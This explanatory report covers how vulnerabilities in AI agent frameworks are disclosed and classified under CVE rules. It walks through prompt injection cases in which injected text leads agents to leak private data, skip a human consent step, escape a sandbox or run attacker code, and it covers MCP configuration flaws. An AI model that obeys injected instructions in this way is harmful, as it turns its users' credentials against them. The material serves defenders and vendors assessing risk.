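# Security vulnerabilities in AI agent frameworks: disclosure, documentation and assessment before adoption

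## Agent frameworks and how software flaws are made public

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a mailbox, editing a file or running a command, and other software carries them out. An agent framework is a software library or toolkit for building agents. An agent platform is a ready-to-run product in which agents already have accounts, storage and connections to other services. Like all software, frameworks and platforms contain mistakes. Some of these are vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to read or alter data, disable a system or otherwise break a security policy. An agent usually works with credentials from a user or organisation, so an attacker who controls the agent can access whatever those credentials allow.

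The software industry's routine for handling vulnerabilities is much older than agents. Someone finds a flaw and tells the vendor privately, the vendor fixes it, and a public notice with a shared identifier lets everyone else know that they should upgrade. The identifiers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which dates from 1999. Abdullahi (2026) reported in November that more than 100,000 CVEs had been disclosed that year. Governments expect agents to fit into the same routine. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released guidance on agents. In the version published by the Australian Signals Directorate, they advise organisations to treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security and, for now, to use agents only for low-risk and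 non-sensitive tasks.

### The parts of an agent system

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The orchestration code, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, carries out these actions. It assembles the text the model receives (the prompt), checks the model's output for requests to use a tool, and runs the tools requested. Tools are functions such as a web search, a database query or a command line. Memory is text the program keeps from one step or session to the next. The program also stores credentials, the passwords, keys and access tokens its tools use to log in to other services.

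Connectors link the agent to tools that run elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connectors. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, each with a written description, to any agent that connects to it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides the system a little differently, with separate components for planning and for communication with other agents, and counts MCP servers as part of the orchestration environment.

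Suppose an office worker asks an agent to go through the week's mail from suppliers and put any meeting they propose in the calendar.

1. The orchestration code builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any notes in memory and the worker's request.
2. The model returns text that names the mail tool and the search it should run.
3. The orchestration code parses this text, fetches the stored mail token and sends the call through a connector to the mail server.
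4. The messages come back, and the orchestration code adds them to the prompt. **Untrusted text enters here**, since anyone who knows the worker's address can write to it.
5. The model processes the longer prompt and returns a second call, to create a calendar entry and invite the supplier.
6. The orchestration code runs that call with the worker's calendar token. **An action leaves the system here**, and nobody can unsend the invitation.
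7. The model produces a short reply for the worker, and the orchestration code may save a note to memory.

A web search, like email, brings strangers' text into the prompt. Tool descriptions enter at the start, and an outsider may have written those too. Chu describes malicious MCP servers whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions to leak data. Memory can bring back text from an earlier session, so a document the agent retrieved once may influence an unrelated task weeks later. According to Chu, orchestration code typically puts tool output back into the prompt without marking how far the model should trust it.

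A trust boundary is a line that data or commands may cross only after a check, such as a login, an allowlist or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits the damage a program can do). In the calendar example, a developer could add one by having the orchestration code compare the recipient with a list of known suppliers, or ask the worker to confirm, just before the invitation goes out.

### Who can install a fix

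Developers use a framework to build agents. When the framework's vendor (the company or open-source project that maintains it) repairs a flaw, the developer still has to move the finished agent to the new version and release it again. The adopter, the organisation that deploys the agent, may be that developer or may depend on one for the update. A platform doesn't need this extra step because its vendor releases the whole product. People use "framework" and "platform" loosely. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched public security notices for "orchestration and agent frameworks" and listed under that heading both LangChain, which is a library, and Flowise, an application with its own server and visual editor.

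Who installs a fix also depends on who hosts the platform. An adopter that hosts it, on its own or rented machines, has to install each fix and stays exposed until it does. If the vendor hosts the platform, the vendor installs the fix for all customers, usually at once. The adopter can then do little about the flaw itself, though it can still disconnect an account, revoke a token or switch off a tool. Many vendors offer both options, so a flaw may be fixed for hosted customers while self-hosted copies remain vulnerable.

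Public records of flaws partly reflect this difference. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require whoever publishes a record to add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" when every known affected product exists only as a fully hosted service, and to leave it out when the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves. An adopter who sees the tag knows that there is nothing to install. However, a single agent can combine hosted and self-hosted software. A self-hosted platform often calls a model hosted by one company and an MCP server run by another.

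### Prompt injection

In the calendar example, the suppliers' mail ended up in the same prompt as the worker's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in an agent's input and the model follows the attacker's instructions. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a candidate's CV meets the requirements for a job, and adds the CV to the prompt. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for an interview. A human reader would not notice the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate never had access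 to the recruiter's system. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's own input.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark which parts of a prompt are data, or try to detect attacks. David C expects these measures to make attacks rarer or less damaging, but thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

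How much harm an injection can do depends on the tools the model can call. The recruiter's model can at worst recommend the wrong person. When a model can call tools, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone without privileges tricks into misusing its own privileges.

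### One flaw from report to upgrade

The ordinary disclosure routine is easiest to follow with a conventional flaw, such as this invented one. ExampleDesk is an open-source agent platform that adopters host themselves. Its file tool is meant to open only documents in one shared folder. A researcher finds that the tool does not check file paths for the two dots that mean "go up one folder", so any logged-in user can use it to read any file the server can read, including the one that stores the platform's keys.

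In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the maintainers, and the details are published at an agreed time. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*, a guide from the site where much open-source software is developed, recommends reporting privately and stating clearly when the researcher intends to publish. If a project gives no security contact, the researcher can publicly ask for one without giving any details of the flaw. GitHub considers it acceptable to publish without the maintainers if they do not respond or if they ask for too long a delay.

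The vendor is responsible for confirming and repairing the flaw. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes tools for this. Maintainers can open a private draft advisory, discuss the flaw there with the finder, and write the fix in a temporary private copy of the code.

While the draft is still private, the maintainers ask for a CVE ID, a public identifier that gives the finder, the vendor, the adopters and the databases one name for the flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that the CVE programme has authorised to assign these IDs within an agreed scope. Many vendors are CNAs for their own products, and the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID. ExampleDesk's maintainers are not a CNA, but GitHub is. It usually reviews a request within 72 hours, then reserves an ID without making anything public. MITRE, the non-profit organisation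 that maintains the programme, acts as a CNA of last resort, and will also take a request from the finder if the vendor will not make one or cannot be reached.

When version 2.4.1 is ready, the maintainers release it and publish the advisory, the public notice of the flaw. It might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | File tool can read files outside the shared folder |
| Identifiers | CVE-1900-10001, and a GHSA ID |
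| Affected versions | 2.0.0 to 2.4.0 |
| Fixed version | 2.4.1 |
| Weakness | CWE-22 |
| Severity | 6.5, Medium (CVSS 3.1) |
| Workaround | Switch off the file tool |

The second part of a real CVE ID is a recent year; the CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900 for examples and tests. Every advisory in GitHub's database has a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) ID, whether or not the flaw also has a CVE ID. A GHSA ID consists of the letters GHSA followed by three groups of four characters.

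The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of mistake. Its entry 22 covers any program that fails to keep a file path inside the intended folder, while the CVE ID refers only to this case in ExampleDesk. This type of mistake is common. Shifat and colleagues counted it 18 times in 295 advisories from 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language-model software.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula that turns a few judgements about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10, which users often read as low, medium, high or critical. An attacker can exploit the ExampleDesk flaw over the network and without special conditions, but needs a login. The attacker can then read all the data, but cannot change anything or stop the service. With these inputs, version 3.1 of the formula gives a score of 6.5.

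Once the advisory is public, GitHub publishes the CVE record as the CNA. The record is a structured entry under the ID. The CVE Program asks CNAs to publish it within 24 hours of disclosing the ID and requires it within 72 hours. The record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw and link to at least one public source other than the record itself, so the advisory must appear before the record or together with it.

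The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, then copies the record, typically within an hour according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. NIST's analysts can add a CWE type, a CVSS score and standardised product names that let other programs match the entry to installed software. Since April 2026, they have done this only for the CVEs NIST prioritises (NIST, 2026). NVD staff do not look for flaws or repair them.

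The adopter usually learns of the flaw from a scanner, a program that checks the versions an organisation uses against such databases. GitHub's own scanner, Dependabot, warns projects that depend on an affected package. GitHub sends these warnings only for advisories that its staff have reviewed, and the review and the alert can take up to 72 hours. If the maintainers published the advisory without a fixed version, the alert lists no safe version to upgrade to. In this example, it lists 2.4.1, and the adopter installs it. The upgrade stops further reading, but a careful adopter also replaces the stored keys in case an attacker has already read them. Between the advisory and the upgrade, attackers can study the flaw while the adopter's copy is still vulnerable.

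This routine suits agents less well for several reasons. ExampleDesk's maintainers could describe their flaw as a missing check in certain versions, and test that the new version included the check. An injected instruction is ordinary language, which an attacker can rephrase endlessly, so a vendor cannot fix the problem by blocking one wording. The model's output also varies, so an attack that worked for the finder may fail when the vendor tries it. An agent's permissions are often broad, and the adopter, rather than the vendor, may have granted them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that has wide write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs, although the insider does not belong to the group allowed to delete them. The standard forms have little room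 for these details. Shifat and colleagues cite an advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software. The advisory correctly lists the weakness as code injection, but its format has no field for recording that an attacker could reach the weakness through prompt templates and model-generated text.

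## What counts as a vulnerability in an agent framework

The ExampleDesk flaw was easy to classify, because the vendor had said the file tool would open only documents in one folder, and it opened others. Reports about agents are often harder to judge. If a stranger's email gets an agent to forward its owner's mail, the researcher who found this may call it a serious vulnerability. The vendor may reply that language models follow instructions and that the owner chose to give the agent a mailbox. The disagreement matters to adopters because an issue that nobody accepts as a vulnerability gets no CVE ID, and their scanners will probably never report it.

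### The CVE Program's definition and rules

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product ...", harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker harms confidentiality by reading data, integrity by altering it, and availability by stopping a system from working. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A vendor can make a policy explicit by writing it down, as ExampleDesk's vendor did for the shared folder. Other policies are implicit, such as the rule that a stranger may not read the owner's mail through the agent.

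Each CNA applies this definition itself, using the programme's operational rules. The current version of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026. In them, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability use "should" or "may", so two CNAs can both follow them and still disagree.

Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Security impacts include an attacker gaining access, a system becoming less available, and other violations of a security policy. A crash that inconveniences only the person who caused it, for example, is just a bug.

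Rule 4.1.3 covers default settings. These matter a great deal for agents because the vendor chooses which tools are on and which actions need confirmation when the adopter first starts the product. CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, including those that an attacker can exploit directly and those whose effect on security is surprising or poorly documented. They may make an exception for a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. They should not treat an authorised user's change to the defaults as a vulnerability if its effects are well documented or commonly understood. The programme warns that these decisions may cause more disputes than others, and it has been cautious about them. In January 2025, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) still listed a proposed vote on letting CNAs assign IDs for insecure defaults as a future topic.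 The August 2026 revision of the rules added further guidance.

Under rule 4.1.6, the ability to get past an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Spam filters, for example, catch most spam but not all of it, and nobody expects a CVE ID for each message they miss. Many agent products include a classifier that scans incoming text for injected instructions. A researcher who rephrases an injection until the classifier misses it has usually not found a vulnerability under this rule.

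Under Rule 4.1.13, CNAs may recognise new vulnerabilities as technology and attitudes change. The programme's examples are encryption methods that faster computers have made unsafe, and products that send data as plain text, which engineers once accepted but now generally don't. Running commands without asking anyone could likewise come to count as a vulnerability in an agent. Under Rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an ID solely on the type of technology, and the programme's examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. A vendor therefore cannot dismiss a report just by calling it an AI problem.

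Other rules favour assignment. When a vendor concludes that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree, but no equivalent rule applies when the vendor concludes that it doesn't. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people at least have a common name for the issue.

This advice has become harder to follow. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July described steep increases in AI-assisted reports, including ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities and findings that ignored a product's trust model. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 29 October show that the board had already discussed asking for stronger evidence and clearer minimum requirements in edge cases. Many reports about agents are borderline, and a CNA with a long queue has an obvious reason to turn such reports down.

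### Weaknesses, misconfigurations, model behaviour and incidents

People often use "vulnerability" for things that the definition leaves out. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as those listed in the CWE catalogue. ExampleDesk's programmers forgot to check file paths, which is a weakness. The missing check was also a vulnerability because the product had been released and a logged-in user could exploit it to read the server's keys. If the code had only ever received fixed file names from the developers, the missing check would still have been a weakness but not a vulnerability, because no attacker could have exploited it.

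A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting that the adopter chose. If ExampleDesk's documentation told adopters to pick a small shared folder and one picked the whole disk, that would be a misconfiguration. If the vendor shipped the product with the whole disk selected by default and didn't say so, CNAs should treat the default as a vulnerability. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software written in Erlang and related languages, asks whether an issue affects users who follow documented practices. If the attack works only against someone who ignored warnings or disabled security features, the issue may not qualify.

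The foundation's guidance also shows how much CNAs can differ. It cites a definition without the clause about security policies, and the foundation assigns an ID only if the issue breaks a security property that the system is designed to enforce. An agent's designers may never have considered whether text on a web page should be able to control the agent. A flaw that allows this could be denied an ID by the foundation and still meet the CVE Program's current definition, under which violating an implicit policy is enough.

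Model behaviour is what a model tends to produce from a given prompt, and no single line of code causes it. It includes false statements, passages memorised from training data and output that follows injected instructions.

An incident is an event in which someone misuses or breaks into a system. A vulnerability can exist for years without an incident, and a thief with a stolen password can cause an incident without any vulnerability. Upgrading removes a flaw but doesn't show whether anyone exploited it earlier. In its account of two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework, Microsoft (2026) advises adopters to work out when they were running a vulnerable version and to search the logs from that period for signs of intrusion, such as unexpected programs started by the agent's process. An adopter who finds any should assume that the attacker controlled the machine, replace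 the credentials the agent could use, and check what other systems the machine could reach.

### Four cases, from a false answer to code on the host

The consequences of a prompt injection range from a misleading sentence to an attacker running programs on the adopter's server. The definition is easy to apply at both ends of this range and harder to apply in between.

In the mildest case, injected text makes the agent say something false, such as when a hidden line in a web page leads it to tell its user that a rival firm has gone bankrupt. The user is worse off, but the attacker has gained no access and every system still works, so under rule 4.1.2 this should not count as a vulnerability. A false statement does have a security impact if somebody relies on it for a security decision. For example, a company might use an agent to decide which login attempts to block, and text planted in a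 log might make it let an intruder in. Even then, the flaw would not normally get a CVE ID if the company built the agent purely for its own use, because CNAs should not assign IDs to products that were never publicly available. This may exclude a good deal of agent software, since frameworks exist to help organisations build their own agents.

The next case is the misuse of a tool the agent was allowed to use. In the earlier calendar example, a supplier's message could contain an instruction to invite an outsider to every meeting that week, agendas included. The agent has permission to send invitations and the calendar tool works correctly, but the outsider learns things the company wanted to keep private. Confidentiality has clearly suffered, although it is hard to point to a check that failed.

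CNAs have assigned IDs for this kind of harm. CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025, concerns GitLab, a platform where developers store code and track work. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which is a task or bug report that only certain users may read. GCVE, a database that republishes CVE records, lists 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the first safe versions. This case was easier to decide than the calendar example would be, because GitLab explicitly bars outsiders from reading private issues.

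For the calendar agent, a CNA would have to rely on an implicit policy or on the default settings. If the platform sends invitations without confirmation by default and the documentation doesn't mention it, the rule on insecure defaults supports assigning an ID. If the vendor requires confirmation and warns against switching it off, but the adopter does so anyway, the same rule supports refusing one. The attack and the damage are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the vendor's settings and documentation.

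A prompt injection is easier to classify as a vulnerability when it bypasses an approval step or a sandbox, because vendors build these to act as trust boundaries. Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for Amazon's agent framework, includes a tool that asks a human for consent before running Python code. Before version 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through a second tool, with a setting that skipped the consent request, so the code ran on the agent's host without anyone's approval. Amazon assigned the flaw CVE-2026-78379, and its August 2026 record appears in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing.

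One of the two Semantic Kernel flaws, CVE-2026-25592, was a sandbox escape. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, with its own files and no access to the host, the machine running the agent. Helper functions on the host copy files in and out. In the .NET version of the framework, someone had accidentally labelled the download function as a tool that the model could call. The model could then specify where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location. An attacker who injected instructions could make the agent create a harmful file in the sandbox and save it on the host where Windows would later run it.

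Microsoft fixed this in version 1.71.0 by removing the label, so that only the developer's own code can call the function, and by adding a check on the destination. A related problem affected uploads in both the Python and .NET versions, where an injected instruction could copy sensitive files from the host into the sandbox. Developers have to switch on the new upload protection themselves, so upgrading alone may not be enough.

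Rule 4.1.6's exclusion for imperfect detectors does not cover the consent step or the sandbox. A sandbox should hold however the attack is worded, and in both cases the vendor restored the boundary with an ordinary code change. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, attributes a similar distinction to the CVE Program's AI Working Group. One of the group's early conclusions was that prompt injections that merely evade detection should generally not get CVE IDs, but that injections that produce a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data, can.

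The last and most serious case is model output that reaches an interpreter, a program that runs text as code. CVE-2026-26030, the other Semantic Kernel flaw, is an example. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it on an agent they had built to find hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city, and the framework inserted that word into a short piece of Python code that it ran to filter the hotels. The framework did not clean the value first, so an attacker who could influence the prompt could get the model to pass code instead of a city, and the framework would run it. A single prompt was enough to start a program on the machine running the agent.

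Semantic Kernel's developers had seen the danger and added a validator. It accepted only one form of expression, rejected a list of dangerous names, and ran the code without Python's usual built-in functions. The researchers found a way round it, partly because the list was incomplete. The flaw still counts as a vulnerability under rule 4.1.6, which excludes bypasses of imperfect defences but makes an exception for a specific flaw in how a technique has been implemented. In any case, the framework was running unchecked input as code. The fix mostly replaced the list of dangerous names with lists of what is allowed, so the filter now accepts only simple operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and approved functions.

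The flaw affected agents that used the Python package before version 1.39.4 and relied on the search tool with its in-memory store in the default configuration. GitHub assigned the ID on Microsoft's behalf. The CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) lists the weakness as code injection and the severity as 10, the maximum. A programmer would recognise the same mistake if the city had come from a web form with no model involved, which is probably why such cases cause so little argument. Microsoft similarly advises developers to treat any value that the model can influence as if the attacker had typed it.

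### Whether a model can have a CVE ID

Microsoft says the model in these attacks worked as designed, by turning language into tool calls, and that the vulnerability was in how much the framework trusted the result. The fixes support this, since Microsoft changed the framework and not the model. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the AI chip and software maker NVIDIA, argues more generally that CVE IDs should be assigned to the frameworks and applications that load and run a model, and almost never to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

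NVIDIA proposes two questions for any suggested model CVE. First, has the model failed to produce outputs from inputs as intended, in a way that violates a security property? Second, is the issue specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and repair it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. Anyone with unlimited access to a model can try to copy it through repeated queries, extract training data from it or feed it misleading inputs. An ID for one model would only tell users that such attacks exist.

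NVIDIA attributes these attacks to flaws in the software around the model. If outsiders can copy a model by querying it, the service should have limited their access or given less detailed outputs. If harmful code runs while a program loads a model file, the fault lies in the file format and the framework that trusted it. Switching to a safer format removes that risk. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, in which the database correctly runs the commands it receives, and the fault lies in the application that passes on an attacker's commands.

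NVIDIA makes one exception, for models whose training data an attacker has poisoned so that the finished weights contain a backdoor. An image classifier with such a backdoor might mislabel every picture that contains a hidden trigger. The problem is reproducible and belongs to one identifiable file, so an ID could help users avoid that file. NVIDIA says only that such models "may warrant" CVE-level tracking and often prefers to check where a model came from. The CVE Program's rules allow for the exception. CNAs may count a product that someone has modified to become malicious, such as one with a backdoor, as a vulnerability, but must not count general-purpose code that its author wrote to be malicious.

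The position is persuasive for the Semantic Kernel flaws, which a new model would not have fixed. It is less convincing elsewhere, partly because NVIDIA describes CVE policy as requiring the violation of a guarantee, while the programme's definition also includes implicit policies, which nobody has guaranteed. Models also differ in how easily they follow injected instructions. If a company updated its model and the new version began obeying text in tool results that the previous version had ignored, users would have good reason to want a name for the problem and a list of affected versions. The adopter would be less safe after the update and no CVE record would show it, even though NVIDIA could correctly answer that the difference is only statistical and that no test could establish that a later version had fully fixed it. Zafran advises treating weaknesses specific to AI as real exposures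 even when they have no ID.

### Is prompt injection alone a vulnerability?

A platform vendor may want to extend NVIDIA's reasoning from models to whole products and conclude that prompt injection alone is not a product vulnerability. "Alone" here means that the attacker got the model to follow an instruction and needed no other flaw. The argument has five premises, each open to objection.

1. *Prompt injection affects every language model, and a vulnerability belongs to a particular product.* An ID for one platform would be arbitrary if all its competitors had the same problem. Against this, a problem can be common to many products and still be a vulnerability in each. Plain-text protocols were once everywhere, and the CVE Program's own example of changing attitudes is an ID for a product that used one. Platforms also differ in the ways that count here, such as which tools they connect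 to untrusted text and which actions they confirm.

2. *The model is working as designed.* It received text and continued it, so nothing has malfunctioned. But the definition includes behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, and a behaviour can do that without being a malfunction. The comparison with SQL injection actually works against the vendor at this point, because an agent platform is in the position of the application.

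3. *A CVE ID should mark something that a vendor can fix.* No vendor knows how to make a model ignore all injected instructions, so the entry would stay open indefinitely. Under rule 4.2.7, however, CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix exists. Vendors can also fix individual routes from an injection to a harmful result, as GitLab and Amazon did. The premise has some force when the only remedy would be a better model. CNAs consider whether problems can be fixed independently when they decide how many vulnerabilities there are, and the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation goes further, asking whether a change in the affected product itself can solve the problem.

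4. *Defences against injection are imperfect by nature, and getting past them doesn't count.* This is a fair reading of rule 4.1.6 if the researcher has shown only that a filter can miss an attack. If the attacker then reads a private file, the report is about the file, and the rule does not excuse that. A vendor that relies on a filter as the only barrier between strangers' text and a powerful tool may also have chosen a technique that is fundamentally ineffective for the purpose, which the rule excepts.

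5. *The adopter gave the agent its permissions, so the adopter is responsible for what it does with them.* The rules support this where an authorised user made a well-documented change to the defaults. They support it much less where the vendor enabled the permissions in advance. There is also a difference between allowing an agent to send mail for its owner and allowing strangers to send mail through it, and the adopter agreed only to the former.

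The argument is sound for the mildest of the four cases, because any agent built on a language model can be made to repeat a false sentence. The argument fails for approval steps, sandboxes and interpreters, where the vendor's own code let the attacker through and a new release could stop it. The main disagreement is about the misuse of permitted tools, and it depends on how much weight a CNA gives to unwritten policies. A vendor could reduce its number of vulnerabilities by promising less if only written promises counted. But if every reasonable expectation counted, almost any agent that can read and send email would need a CVE ID, and adopters would learn little from seeing one. The current rules prevent neither outcome, although the advice to assign an ID when in doubt favours the researcher.

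### The AI Working Group's draft playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to give CNAs more specific guidance on such questions. According to Zafran, it formed the AI Working Group in August 2024. By January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get IDs, and a blog post about its work appeared on 18 February (CVE Program, 2025). A first draft of the document, which the group by then called a playbook, was due for review on 12 May, together with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records.

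The board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe it as a guide for organisations that release products with AI in them, meant to clarify when flaws in such products should receive CVE IDs. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on model deserialisation bugs, in which a program runs an attacker's code while loading a model file. The working group stressed that most issues arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Board members wanted more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. They also supported a separate proposal to publish case studies on the CVE website. They had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

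The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since then. The notes of the July 2026 forum do not mention it, although the forum was about AI and participants complained about the work of deciding which reports qualify. The operational rules of August 2026 do not mention prompt injection. CNAs therefore still have to work from the general rules.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) don't always agree on what counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a dispute between two unnamed CNAs that the board reviewed in January 2026. One of them, a vendor, initially decided that a reported issue was not a vulnerability. The other took up the case on the researcher's behalf and eventually published a CVE record itself. The dispute may not have involved an agent, but it shows that a vendor's refusal is not necessarily final. Some board members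 said that existing guidance did not clearly cover every scenario. Members broadly agreed that CNAs and researchers would have fewer misunderstandings if the programme documented such decisions and the reasons for them more clearly.

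## When one design makes many products vulnerable

Microsoft was clearly responsible for the two flaws in Semantic Kernel, since it had written the faulty code and could repair it. Responsibility is harder to assign when many vendors build on the same design. MCP, for example, is a written specification. The MCP project also publishes official software development kits (SDKs), libraries that implement the specification in Python, TypeScript and other programming languages, and many vendors include an SDK in their agent products. When an attacker takes over a product through its MCP features, the cause may be an unsafe design in the specification, a bad implementation in the SDK, or careless use of a sound SDK by the product's developers.

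Who has to make the repair depends on whether the mistake is in the kit or in how products use it. A mistake in the kit needs one correction, which each vendor gets by upgrading. If the mistake is in how products use the kit, upgrading doesn't help and every vendor has to change its own code. The location of the mistake also determines how many CVE IDs there are and which products the records name, and therefore what an adopter's scanner can find.

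### One ID or several

Under the CVE Program's rules, problems count as separate vulnerabilities if they are "independently fixable", which roughly means that someone could fix one without fixing the other. CNAs should give each such problem its own ID, but use a single ID if they cannot tell whether the problems are independently fixable. Two faults that cause harm only in combination count as one vulnerability.

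Suppose the file tool in ExampleDesk, an invented platform, came from an open-source library that three rival platforms also use, and the library lacks the path check. Under rule 4.2.13, a CNA must not assign more than one ID, because the four products share the vulnerable code. Each vendor should cite the library's ID in its own advisory. If ExampleDesk's vendor were a CNA and noticed the flaw first, it would have to notify the library's vendor and, if that vendor were also a CNA, let it assign the ID. If the four vendors had instead each written their own file tool and happened to make the same mistake, there should be four IDs. A CNA should also assign four if it does not know whether the products share code.

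Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or follow its specification. For example, the library might be able to restrict itself to one folder, but only if the developer names the folder. If all four vendors forgot to name one, they still had a secure way to use the library, so a CNA must assign a separate ID to each vulnerable product it knows of. If the library had no such option, none of the vendors could have used it safely, and a CNA must assign a single ID for all the vulnerable products. When a CNA is unsure whether a secure way exists, it should assign separate IDs.

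Some MCP flaws clearly originate in a development kit. NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2299* describes one in the official Python kit, which did not check who had created a session before version 1.27.2. A logged-in client could therefore send messages into another client's session if it knew the session's identifier. Even developers who had followed the instructions were exposed, and the maintainers fixed the problem with a single change to the kit. In April 2026, a much larger group of products was found to have a problem that was harder to attribute.

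### How MCP starts a local server

An MCP server can run on a remote machine and communicate over the web, or run on the same machine as the agent. For local servers, MCP usually uses standard input and output (stdio), the channels through which a program exchanges text with another program it has started. The agent product therefore has to start the server. It reads a command from a configuration, which gives the name of a program and the options to run it with, and passes the command to the kit. The kit runs the command without checking that it starts an MCP server.

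On a personal computer this is usually harmless, because the owner writes the configuration and could run any program anyway. It becomes dangerous when someone else can influence the configuration. Many agent platforms run on a shared server and have a web page for adding MCP servers. If the page accepts any command, anyone who can reach it can run programs on that server with the platform's privileges and may be able to access the platform's stored credentials.

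The security company OX Security published its research on this pattern on 15 April 2026. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the affected products by how an outsider could influence the command.

| Route to the command | Examples | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|
| The settings for adding an MCP server accept any command | LiteLLM, Bisheng, Agent Zero, GPT Researcher | LiteLLM and Bisheng released fixes |
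| The product restricts which programs can run, but some permitted programs can start others | Upsonic, Flowise | Upsonic added a warning |
| Injected text makes a coding assistant change its own configuration | Windsurf | No fix listed |
| The settings page offers no local servers, but the software behind it still accepts them | DocsGPT, Letta | Both fixed their hosted services |

Letta also shows why hosting matters. Its hosted customers are safe, but OX Security still lists every version of its self-hosted software as affected.

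OX Security found the coding-assistant problem in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot too, but its reports led to a CVE ID only for Windsurf. The other assistants ask the user for approval at least once before the configuration changes, so their vendors do not consider the problem a vulnerability. The researchers object that the user may approve a change without knowing what is in it, and an approval step is indeed a weak trust boundary if the user cannot see the command.

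Other researchers had already found the same problem in individual products. OX Security lists five such CVE IDs from 2025 and 2026, including ones for the chat application LibreChat and the server-testing tool MCP Inspector.

### The scale of the problem

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives much larger figures. The company estimates that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. These figures measure different things. A download is one fetched copy, and automated systems may fetch the same kit many times a day. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the kits at more than 400 million a month by July, which shows that MCP is popular but is weak evidence of how many machines a stranger could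 take over. A publicly accessible server also may not let strangers change its configuration.

The researchers directly demonstrated a smaller but still serious impact. They ran commands on six live platforms and got a test entry into nine of the 11 MCP registries they tried, which are directories where users look for servers to install. OX Security counts more than 30 disclosures to vendors and at least ten CVE IDs, although its summary table lists Bisheng and Jaaz under the same ID. Its product-by-product advisory lists a different ID for Jaaz and has 17 entries, 12 of them with IDs.

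### Intended behaviour or a design flaw

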